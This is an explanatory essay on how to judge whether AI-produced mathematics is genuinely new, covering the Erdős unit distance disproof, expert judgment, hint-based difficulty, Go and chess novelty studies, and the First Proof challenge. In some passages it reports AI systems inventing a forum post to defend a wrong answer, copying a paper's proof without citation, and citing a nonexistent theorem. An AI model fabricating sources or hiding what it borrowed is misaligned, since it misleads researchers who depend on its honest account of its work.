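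### Forty results from a solver that usually fails

Breadth can look like skill when we see only the successes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer runs it once on each of 4,000 problems. On average it would solve 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 of them, and the total would usually fall between about 28 and 52. Forty solved problems would be extraordinary, but the model would still have a 99% chance of failing on any one problem chosen in advance. A mathematician with the same 1% chance who tried a new problem every month for 40 years would solve about five.

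If the developer then ran the same model on 8,000 problems of similar difficulty, the expected total would rise to 80. To detect a rise in skill, we need to measure the success rate on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget for each.

A model that solves 40 of 4,000 problems in one run might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might reliably solve those 40 and be unable to solve the other 3,960. Repeated runs are needed to distinguish these cases. With 100 independent attempts at each problem, the model would solve about 63% of the list in the first case, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, but still only 40 problems in the second.

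Someone also has to recognise the successful attempts. This is easy for proofs in Lean but harder when the solution must work under conditions the model can't test. On OWE-Bench, choosing the best of eight attempts after official grading raised Claude Fable 5.2's average from 54.6% to 68.3%. Cole and colleagues found that agents choosing by their own test scores would keep only about half of the gain from repeated attempts.

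### When speed and breadth are enough

Defenders of the leap forecast can reply that enough speed and breadth will take models to results that no human team would ever reach. Suppose an expert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in a month of work. Solving it would take more than 800 years of expert time on average, which no university would pay for. If a model had the same chance of success in each one-hour attempt, 1,000 copies running in parallel would find a solution in about ten hours on average. Humans could in principle have solved the problem too, but that would make no practical difference.

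Broad knowledge can have a similar effect. The computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning many quantum games at once falls as the number of games grows. Yuen proved a weaker version in 2016, and the stronger version Yuen had wanted was among OpenAI's ten results. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Yuen says that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and gets further by using techniques that specialists in other areas probably knew between them. The right team of humans might have found it, but nobody had known which people to put together.

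Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A very fast system, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. So although the forms are good at different tasks at first, they could achieve the same things in the long run.

For someone who only needs the result, the distinction between better work and faster, cheaper or broader work stops mattering once matching the result would take more human effort than anyone would ever put in. Dębiak's guess of a few extra days falls far short of that point, while 800 years is far beyond it. People have already worked on famous open problems for decades, so we know more about when more human effort stops helping much on them than we do for a new benchmark.

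The distinction still matters for predicting what models will do next. Extra copies help most when the work divides into separate attempts and someone can tell which attempts succeeded. They help much less when each step depends on the one before it, or when the work has to wait for an experiment. More copies also won't fix a weakness that all of them share. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, current agents asked to propose new physics problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They also find agents poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. These observations are informal, but if they are right, running more copies could multiply the effort that goes into questions a good physicist would have dropped.

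## Asking experts whether a result is new

A model that solves a problem after specialists have failed for decades may still have used an old idea, such as a textbook method that nobody in the field had thought to try. A result also needs to be more than correct and unpublished. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining together a few well-known facts, and that people disagree in practice about what "novel" means. It takes people who know the field to tell a new idea from a new use of an old one, and their answers depend on what they know about the author and whether they have already seen the solution.

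### How to run the judgment

The judges should come from the field that posed the problem and from any field that supplied the methods, since an idea that surprises a geometer may be routine for a number theorist. Ideally, they shouldn't know whether the author is a machine. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarises a blind study that Si and colleagues ran with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts, though less feasible.

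The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), shows that such ratings can change a lot once the ideas are tried. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each a human or machine idea. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on it, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. The underlying ideas were the same, so part of the first novelty score probably reflected how they sounded as proposals. The models in the two studies were much weaker than those of 2026, so the studies are more useful for learning how to run a review than for judging what current models can do.

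A single novelty score also hides what judges disagree about, since one may be rating the answer and another the method. It helps to ask separately whether anyone knew the answer, whether anyone knew the techniques, whether anyone had used them on this kind of problem, and whether other researchers are likely to reuse the idea. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) keeps only submissions whose reviewers agreed about their originality. This makes the data cleaner but excludes contested cases, and a claimed leap would almost certainly be contested.

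Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to find something more predictable once we know how it turned out. The best protection is a record, made before the problem was solved, of which answer the experts expected, how hard they thought the problem was, and which approaches they considered hopeless. Organisers can also mix the machine's work with recent human work, so that hindsight affects both.

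Using another language model as the judge would be much cheaper, but this doesn't work well yet. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. The judges often missed that a question was narrow or tied too closely to its source. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models gave reasons much like the experts', but their scores differed considerably, so a model's verdict can be wrong even when its explanation sounds sensible.

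### The unit distance problem

The best-documented expert judgment of a machine's proof concerns a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

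Erdős found that a large grid has more pairs of points at distance 1 if we shrink it. Suppose neighbouring points are 1 apart. A point far from the edges has 4 others at distance 1, but 12 at distance 5. Four of those 12 are five steps along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all 12 are at distance 1.

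Other distances give more partners. A squared distance of 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32, and numbers with more prime factors of this kind give more still. But larger distances need larger grids. With the best choice, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total eventually falls below n to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

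OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had built the model for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics, and had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each wrote a commentary on it. They published the commentaries together as *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

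We have some record of what experts thought of this problem before it was solved. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In April 2026, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, included the problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month. We can therefore be confident that experts did not inflate the problem's importance after a machine solved it.

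### From a grid to number fields

Each point of the old grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, which is 2 for this field. Among the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and splits like this produce the extra ways of writing a number as a sum of two squares.

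Erdős kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model fixed a set of primes and used fields of higher and higher degree. In suitable fields, an ordinary prime splits into more factors as the degree rises, and the number of ways to combine those factors grows exponentially. The integers of such a field form a regular grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction projects part of that grid onto the plane, where a great many pairs of points are exactly 1 apart.

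Fixing the primes changes how fast the number of pairs grows. Let d be the degree. The arrangement has about A^d points, each with at least about B^d partners on average, where A and B are constants greater than 1. If n = A^d, then B^d = n^δ, where δ = log B / log A. The number of pairs is therefore at least about n^(1 + δ), and δ does not shrink as n grows. For example, if A = 1,000,000 and B = 1.21, δ is about 0.014.

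It is hard to keep B above 1 because the complexity of high-degree fields can cancel the gain from the extra factors. The model used an infinite sequence of fields, called a Golod–Shafarevich tower, in which this complexity stays limited as the degree rises.

The original proof didn't give a value for δ. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014.

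### What the nine mathematicians wrote

The remarks have clear strengths as expert judgment, since the nine include specialists in both combinatorics and number theory and gave their reasons under their own names. But OpenAI had asked for their comments, they knew that the author was a machine, and they had no common scale for judging the result. Scientific American reports that they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Hiding the author's identity would have been nearly impossible, because everyone in the field would have asked who had solved such a famous problem.

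Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement and wrote that the model had succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. He thought it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem. Daniel Litt described it as the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Arul Shankar made the strongest claim about originality, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

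Bloom was impressed too, but less so once he learned that the proof was a counterexample and saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He thought people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four unlikely conditions. They had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that the necessary fields existed. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

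Alon and colleagues trace most of the proof's methods to earlier work. Golod and Shafarevich published their towers in 1964, and coding theorists were using them to build high-dimensional grids by the 1980s. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument on a different problem. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than this proof needs. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit to place points in a plane. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related ideas.

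Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new that nobody saw coming. This is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic would be, because OpenAI had good reason to stress originality.

The result of this test is mixed, judged by the outcomes set out earlier. The experts recognised the techniques, as critics predict, but people who had spent years on the problem were surprised to see them used here.

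### Would experts have found it anyway?

Wood believes that the nine would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. A Mathematical Association of America column similarly credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known approaches, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

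Wood's imagined group has a large advantage over anyone who worked on the problem before, because its members know they are looking for a counterexample and someone has already chosen the right specialists. Wood herself says there was no particular reason to assemble them without the model's proof. Bloom, Sawin and others later used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom told New Scientist, in an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

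One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample beforehand, using number fields whose degree stays below a fixed limit. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea intimidating because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Sawin explains why the obvious first attempt would have been discouraging. Anyone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally choose one new field and let the number of points grow. This gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field they choose. The calculation gives no reason to expect a field of higher degree to help, so a sensible researcher would probably stop. The bound improves only when the degree also grows without limit. This explanation is better evidence of the problem's difficulty than anyone's impression of it now, because other mathematicians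 can check the calculation.

The fact that an idea seems natural in hindsight is also poor evidence that it was easy to find. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes much of the very best human mathematics as surprising at first and natural in hindsight. He adds that the methods should be hard to stumble on, so experts need to assess how likely someone would be to find them by chance.

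### Why a counterexample came as a relief

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, which was "a big relief".

Gowers reasoned that a proof would probably have required a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by luck after trying many things. He could imagine that this had happened, but stressed that he wasn't claiming it had.

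By August, he had looked more closely at the distinction and found it less clear. Logicians can rewrite many theorems as statements that something exists, and a counterexample can contain a deep idea. In 1981, Gluskin chose geometric spaces at random to answer a question about how different two spaces of the same dimension can be, and other mathematicians took up the method. Judges should therefore grade the idea rather than mark down every counterexample.

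Gowers now suspects that models do well wherever broad knowledge and many attempts are enough, which includes many searches for examples. He thinks people may still be better at sensing which approaches are worth pursuing. He also notes that experts are often amazed by these proofs at first, then decide that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with the right small hint.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

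Gowers's group at Cambridge has tried to turn that reaction into a measure. Roughly, the group defines a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. We can count that length in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes.

One objection is that an expert without the hints could try all 2^k sequences of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests a measure of roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof with the hints. Suppose that trying one sequence takes an hour and that t falls as the hints get longer, as in the invented figures below.

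| Length of hints (k) | Hours to finish (t) | 2^k + t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 4 bits | 1,000 | 1,016 |
| 8 bits | 100 | 356 |
| 12 bits | 20 | 4,116 |

The smallest total is 356, so we can take that as the proof's difficulty. Suppose a second proof needs 20 bits of hints before an expert can finish it in 100 hours. Its total is 1,048,676, almost 3,000 times as high, although its hints are only two and a half times as long.

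For the unit distance proof, Gowers suggests three hints. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalise the best known construction, which leads naturally from the grid to Gaussian integers and then to other number fields. The third, which Sawin proposed, is to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Sawin thought this would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise.

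The first hint, to disprove the conjecture rather than prove it, provides more than one bit because most experts thought the conjecture was true, and Gowers had never considered trying to disprove it. If an expert gives a counterexample a 5% chance, learning that one exists provides log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. That is 3.3 bits more than an even choice, and it multiplies 2^k by ten. In the table, the 4-bit total rises to 1,160 and the 8-bit total to 2,660, so the shorter set of hints is now the best option and the difficulty roughly triples. The model seems to have needed no such hint, since Shankar reports that most of its edited reasoning was devoted to finding a counterexample.

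Even allowing for this surprise, Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short. He suspects an expert would have needed a much longer set to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related question, the smallest number of different distances that n points can have. Their proof brought several unexpected tools into the field, which mathematicians then used to solve many other problems.

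By the same formula, a solver that tries sequences 1,000 times as fast can search about 10 more bits in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Getting from 8 bits to 20 would take a solver 4,096 times as fast. A faster solver can therefore find many proofs that need short hints and still fail on proofs that need long ones, unless it also gets better at choosing what to try.

Gowers admits that he is speculating, and nobody has measured k for either proof. Its value would also depend on the expert, since a number theorist wouldn't need to be told about towers. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, offers a version that researchers can measure on language models. If a prompt is worth b bits, reproducing the result without it typically takes 2^b times as much computation. In a small test on 12 school-level problems, Pass gave a model the first step of a correct solution. The step helped consistently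 on only six problems and did harm on some of the others.

Experts' opinions about which hints would have helped may be just as unreliable. A better test would be for researchers to give the hints one at a time to specialists who hadn't seen the proof, and record how long they took to finish the proof themselves. For a famous problem, researchers would have to run this test before announcing the result.

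### Gangloff's modes of invention

Hint length measures how hard an idea is to find, but not what kind of idea it is. Gangloff's classification of four ways mathematicians create new concepts and connections helps identify the kind. He divides three of them into a part that current models might manage and a part he thinks they can't. He treats the fourth, borrowing from science, separately because he thinks it depends on a kind of model that can experiment in simulated worlds.

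| Mode | Human example | Within reach of models, according to Gangloff | Out of reach, according to Gangloff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: turning a practice into mathematics | George Boole's algebra of "and", "or" and "not" | Scoring a proposed formal description by what follows from it | Noticing which practice deserves one |
| Analogical: borrowing a structure from science | Harmonic analysis, which grew out of Joseph Fourier's work on heat | No part assigned to current models | Noticing which physical pattern is worth borrowing, until models can experiment in simulated worlds |
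| Problem-driven: inventing what a problem requires | Non-Euclidean geometry, after centuries of failed attempts to prove the parallel postulate | Finding an example or counterexample | Creating a theory that reorganises the subject |
| Bridging: connecting distant fields | A 2021 link between two descriptions of knots | Spotting a link between quantities people can already compute | Building new machinery where no link exists |

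In the knot example, a machine-learning model found the correlation, and a human mathematician then worked out the theorem that explained it.

In all four modes, Gangloff distinguishes between proposing a statement because it fits a pattern and proposing it because it would lead to another result the mathematician wants. Gerhard Frey had the second reason when he contributed to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He took a hypothetical counterexample to the theorem and built from it a curve that ought not to exist. Gangloff thinks models can work backwards from a goal through known lemmas, but can't invent an object like Frey's curve.

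On this scale, the unit distance proof is a problem-driven counterexample that also connects two fields, using methods that already existed in one of them. Gangloff considers both kinds of result within reach, so the proof is consistent with his view. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly sorts AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

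### Can recombination produce a new concept?

Gangloff also makes the stronger claim that recombination alone can never produce the parts in the last column. But he accepts that every new definition consists of existing ones. Galois, for example, built his groups out of permutations, which mathematicians already knew. A language model can write down any definition that mathematicians can express in words and symbols, so recombination in this broad sense can produce any of them.

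The claim therefore depends on a narrower sense of recombination, a search among the kind of objects the problem specifies. That is a fair description of FunSearch, but it fits the unit distance proof less well. The problem was to find points in a plane, and the model searched among number fields, which the problem doesn't mention. Number fields were already known, but nobody had told the model to search there. Gangloff distinguishes searching a given space from inventing a new one, which leaves out this middle case, where the solver chooses a known space it wasn't given.

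A weaker claim, that new concepts would be rare but not impossible, is more plausible. Almost all possible definitions are useless, so a system has to recognise a promising one before anyone has worked out its consequences. This ability is close to the sense of direction that Gowers found lacking in the models he used in August 2026. Better training might make new concepts less rare.

Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, tried to measure the novelty of each step in a proof that Claude had produced that summer, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. They compared the proof's 2,399 components with Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. They tested whether an automatic prover could rebuild each component from the library, and whether the component's structure resembled anything already there. One inequality about matrices was easy to rebuild from known results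 but had an unusual structure, and Anthropic had already identified it as the proof's new idea.

However, the method can only detect what is new to Mathlib. It gave its highest surprise score to an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, because nobody had yet added it to the library. Even a new inequality would not be a concept in Gangloff's sense. He suggests that a real concept will usually be short, and that mathematicians will reuse it to prove things they couldn't prove before.

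On the day of an announcement, no panel can check whether other mathematicians will reuse a method. Later work on the sum-product conjecture shows that people found the unit distance method useful, but the part they reused was a way of applying known objects. Gowers says he would be convinced that models had gone further if they produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about avoiding patterns in large sets. That solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians then rushed to find out what else they could do with it.

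## Checking whether a strategy was in the training data

Experts can recognise an old idea only if they have seen it before. A language model is trained on far more text than any of them has read, so a method that surprises every specialist in a field may still come from a forgotten thesis or a paper in a distant subject. To rule this out, someone has to compare the model's strategy with what people had already written. This is manageable in board games, because collectors have recorded professional games for decades in a notation that computers can search.

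### Dating new moves in Go

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a collection to study how human play changed after AlphaGo. The study analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

They compared each game with every earlier game in the collection to find its first novel move. If an earlier game had the same first nine moves, but none had the same first ten, then Move 10 was the novel move. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the move number, so this game would score 50. A higher score means that the players departed from earlier games sooner. Scores rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong Go programs became available, even though they should tend to fall over time because every recorded game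 leaves fewer early sequences untried.

Novel moves also got better. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each human move with the program's choice, so that a move that gave up 3 percentage points of winning chances scored 97 out of 100. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

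Players might have just memorised the programs' moves, as critics suspect language models of doing with human work. Shin and colleagues tested this. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves after Move 20 also improved, although by then 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the record, so memorised sequences were little use. The team also added 600,000 moves by a Go program to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying such moves, many of their novelties would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novel moves hardly changed.

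We would like to check language models in the same way, by adding a suspected source to the record and seeing whether the strategy still counts as new. But this standard of novelty is easy to meet. Almost every Go game, even a badly played one, contains a new sequence by Move 21, and a familiar plan counts as new if one stone is in a different place. We can use the index to find when a sequence of moves first appeared, but not when the idea behind it did.

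### Finding chess concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ideas instead of new moves. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had also considered, and looked for a list of weights v such that

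v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. They also wanted as few non-zero weights as possible. Such a v measures something that AlphaZero's plan tends to increase and the alternatives don't. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

Many of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on other examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

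The team then removed concepts that human games could account for. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns in the numbers each set of positions produced. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the patterns from grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%.

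Finally, Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
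| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to expect strange moves, although such experienced players look for them anyway.

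In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White would have been losing if the pawn had not moved. Chess players knew every element of this plan, but not this way of combining them.

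AlphaZero also shows that a match with human knowledge doesn't prove copying. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network's internal numbers encode many human chess concepts, which it must have learned through self-play. A language model that uses a published idea may also have rediscovered it, but outsiders can rarely tell.

### The Erdős problems that already had answers

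The simplest check on a language model is to search the literature for its solution. An episode in October 2025 shows how easily people can skip this step. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, it began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems and asked ChatGPT about number 339, which the site listed as open. ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems.

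Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with the answer. Demis Hassabis called the claim embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

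The searches were impressive because they found answers that people had missed. Sawhney and Sellke describe them in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The solution to problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled problem 515 didn't mention Erdős or his question. It proved a more general result in different vocabulary, so a search for the wording of the problem would probably have missed it.

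Later projects produced the same mixture of new and old solutions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the project addressed 13 of them. Five solutions seemed new, and the team found earlier solutions to the other eight problems in the literature. The survey also cites a public register with about two dozen AI solutions that people matched to comparable published work only afterwards.

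### What a failed search tells us

Mathematicians now also post their failed searches on Bloom's site. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. A failed search is stronger evidence if the search would usually find a solution that had been published. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a solution has been published, and the search would find it 80% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that a published solution exists drops to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. Searching for the key idea of a proof is harder, because the idea may have appeared in answer to a different question. If the search would find a published idea only 30% of the time, the same 30% starting chance drops only to 0.21/0.91, or about 23%.

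Even the people who pose a question can miss a published answer. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain type of error-correcting code needs, which they had wondered about for years. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer with faulty arguments and a forum post it had made up. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound. They later showed without its help that the bound was exact. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound.

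Guruswami and Gopalan think GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". But GPT-5 reached the proof only after several failures, and the argument is based on a classical theorem, so GPT-5 may instead have rediscovered it. In response to a fresh query, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. Asking a model for its sources is therefore useful, but its first answer is not reliable.

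### First Proof's unpublished solutions

A cleaner approach is to use problems whose solutions are still private. In February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians started First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own unfinished papers. Each problem had a proof of at most five pages. Anyone could enter, with any amount of human help, and the organisers released their solutions after about a week. They didn't grade the entries, so the first round has no official score.

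The secrecy failed in one case. Scientific American reports that the Fields medalist Martin Hairer had forgotten about a partial proof on his personal website, and a web archive still had a copy. The team had tried the problems on language models beforehand but hadn't discovered the proof.

OpenAI entered an unreleased model in First Proof. The company judged that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and was no longer confident in a sixth (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. So the entry was good evidence that the model could help produce such proofs, but weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

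*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tightened the rules. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. They accepted only publicly available models, either alone or inside a harness, which is a program that calls a model repeatedly and checks its work. The people who contributed problems could discuss them only with AI services that kept no data, and had to describe in advance what was new about their solutions. The organisers dropped two candidate problems because a model found a published result from which the answer followed quickly.

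Thirty experts then judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
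| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. Technical faults lowered at least one system's score and possibly two. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept failing, and the organisers think it plausible that the system would otherwise have solved the problem. Momus's developers also reported corrupted runs.

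The referees' comments give better evidence than the scores of where the ideas came from. In a 2025 paper, Richard Schwartz had answered the question of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Problem 2 was a variant of that question, in which he changed the setting so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. In his advance statement, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the new problem fairly quickly, whereas someone who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

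Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA system's proof also reused the labels and left the paper out of its bibliography. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background to a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues note that referees would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

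Problem 5 is the best evidence in the other direction. The problem was to determine whether a certain equation, which describes heat flow with random disturbances, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its human authors, a team with different specialties, had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil proved by a different route that the equation can't, and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Its main tools were in the literature, but it was not a copy of the authors' unpublished solution.

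No system solved Problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on an equivalent theorem it cited from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. So a model's citations can omit sources it used, and can also include results that don't exist.

A model can't copy a private solution unless the solution leaks, so First Proof can help show whether a model needs a published answer. But the model could still adapt the proof of a similar result. Like *TheoPhysEval*, First Proof also uses only problems that people have already solved, so it can't show that a model exceeds the best experts.

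### Training a model only on older text

Another option is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery on its own. For example, a model whose training text ended before 2022 could not have copied Alon's proof about codes. If it produced the same argument without internet access, we would know it had rediscovered the proof.

The date limit has to apply to everything the model learns from. Developers might take the original training text from before 2022 but then use newer mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, or let the model search the web. Documents can also carry the wrong date. For example, a scan of a nineteenth-century book may include a modern introduction that explains which of the book's ideas turned out to matter. The question itself can also give the answer away. Asking a model trained on physics up to 1907 whether gravity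 and acceleration might be equivalent supplies Einstein's main insight.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Much less text survives from before 1907 than from before 2022, so a model trained on the older text might fail because it is weaker. A fairer experiment would train two models on equal amounts of text, but leave the suspected source and everything derived from it out of one model's training data. If only the model trained with the source solved the problem, the source probably mattered. For a frontier model, this would mean repeating a very expensive training run, and researchers would first have to guess which source to remove.

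### Measuring how likely the key step was

Researchers who have the base model can instead measure how likely it was to write the key step before reinforcement learning. The probability of the step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the step takes 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the step has a probability of about one in a million.

That is weak evidence of novelty, because an ordinary sentence of the same length could score just as low. The same idea can also be written in many ways, and the calculation covers only one. A better test is to have the base model continue the proof many times and ask mathematicians how many continuations contain the idea in any wording. If 3 in 10,000 do, the base model could already produce the idea, though rarely.

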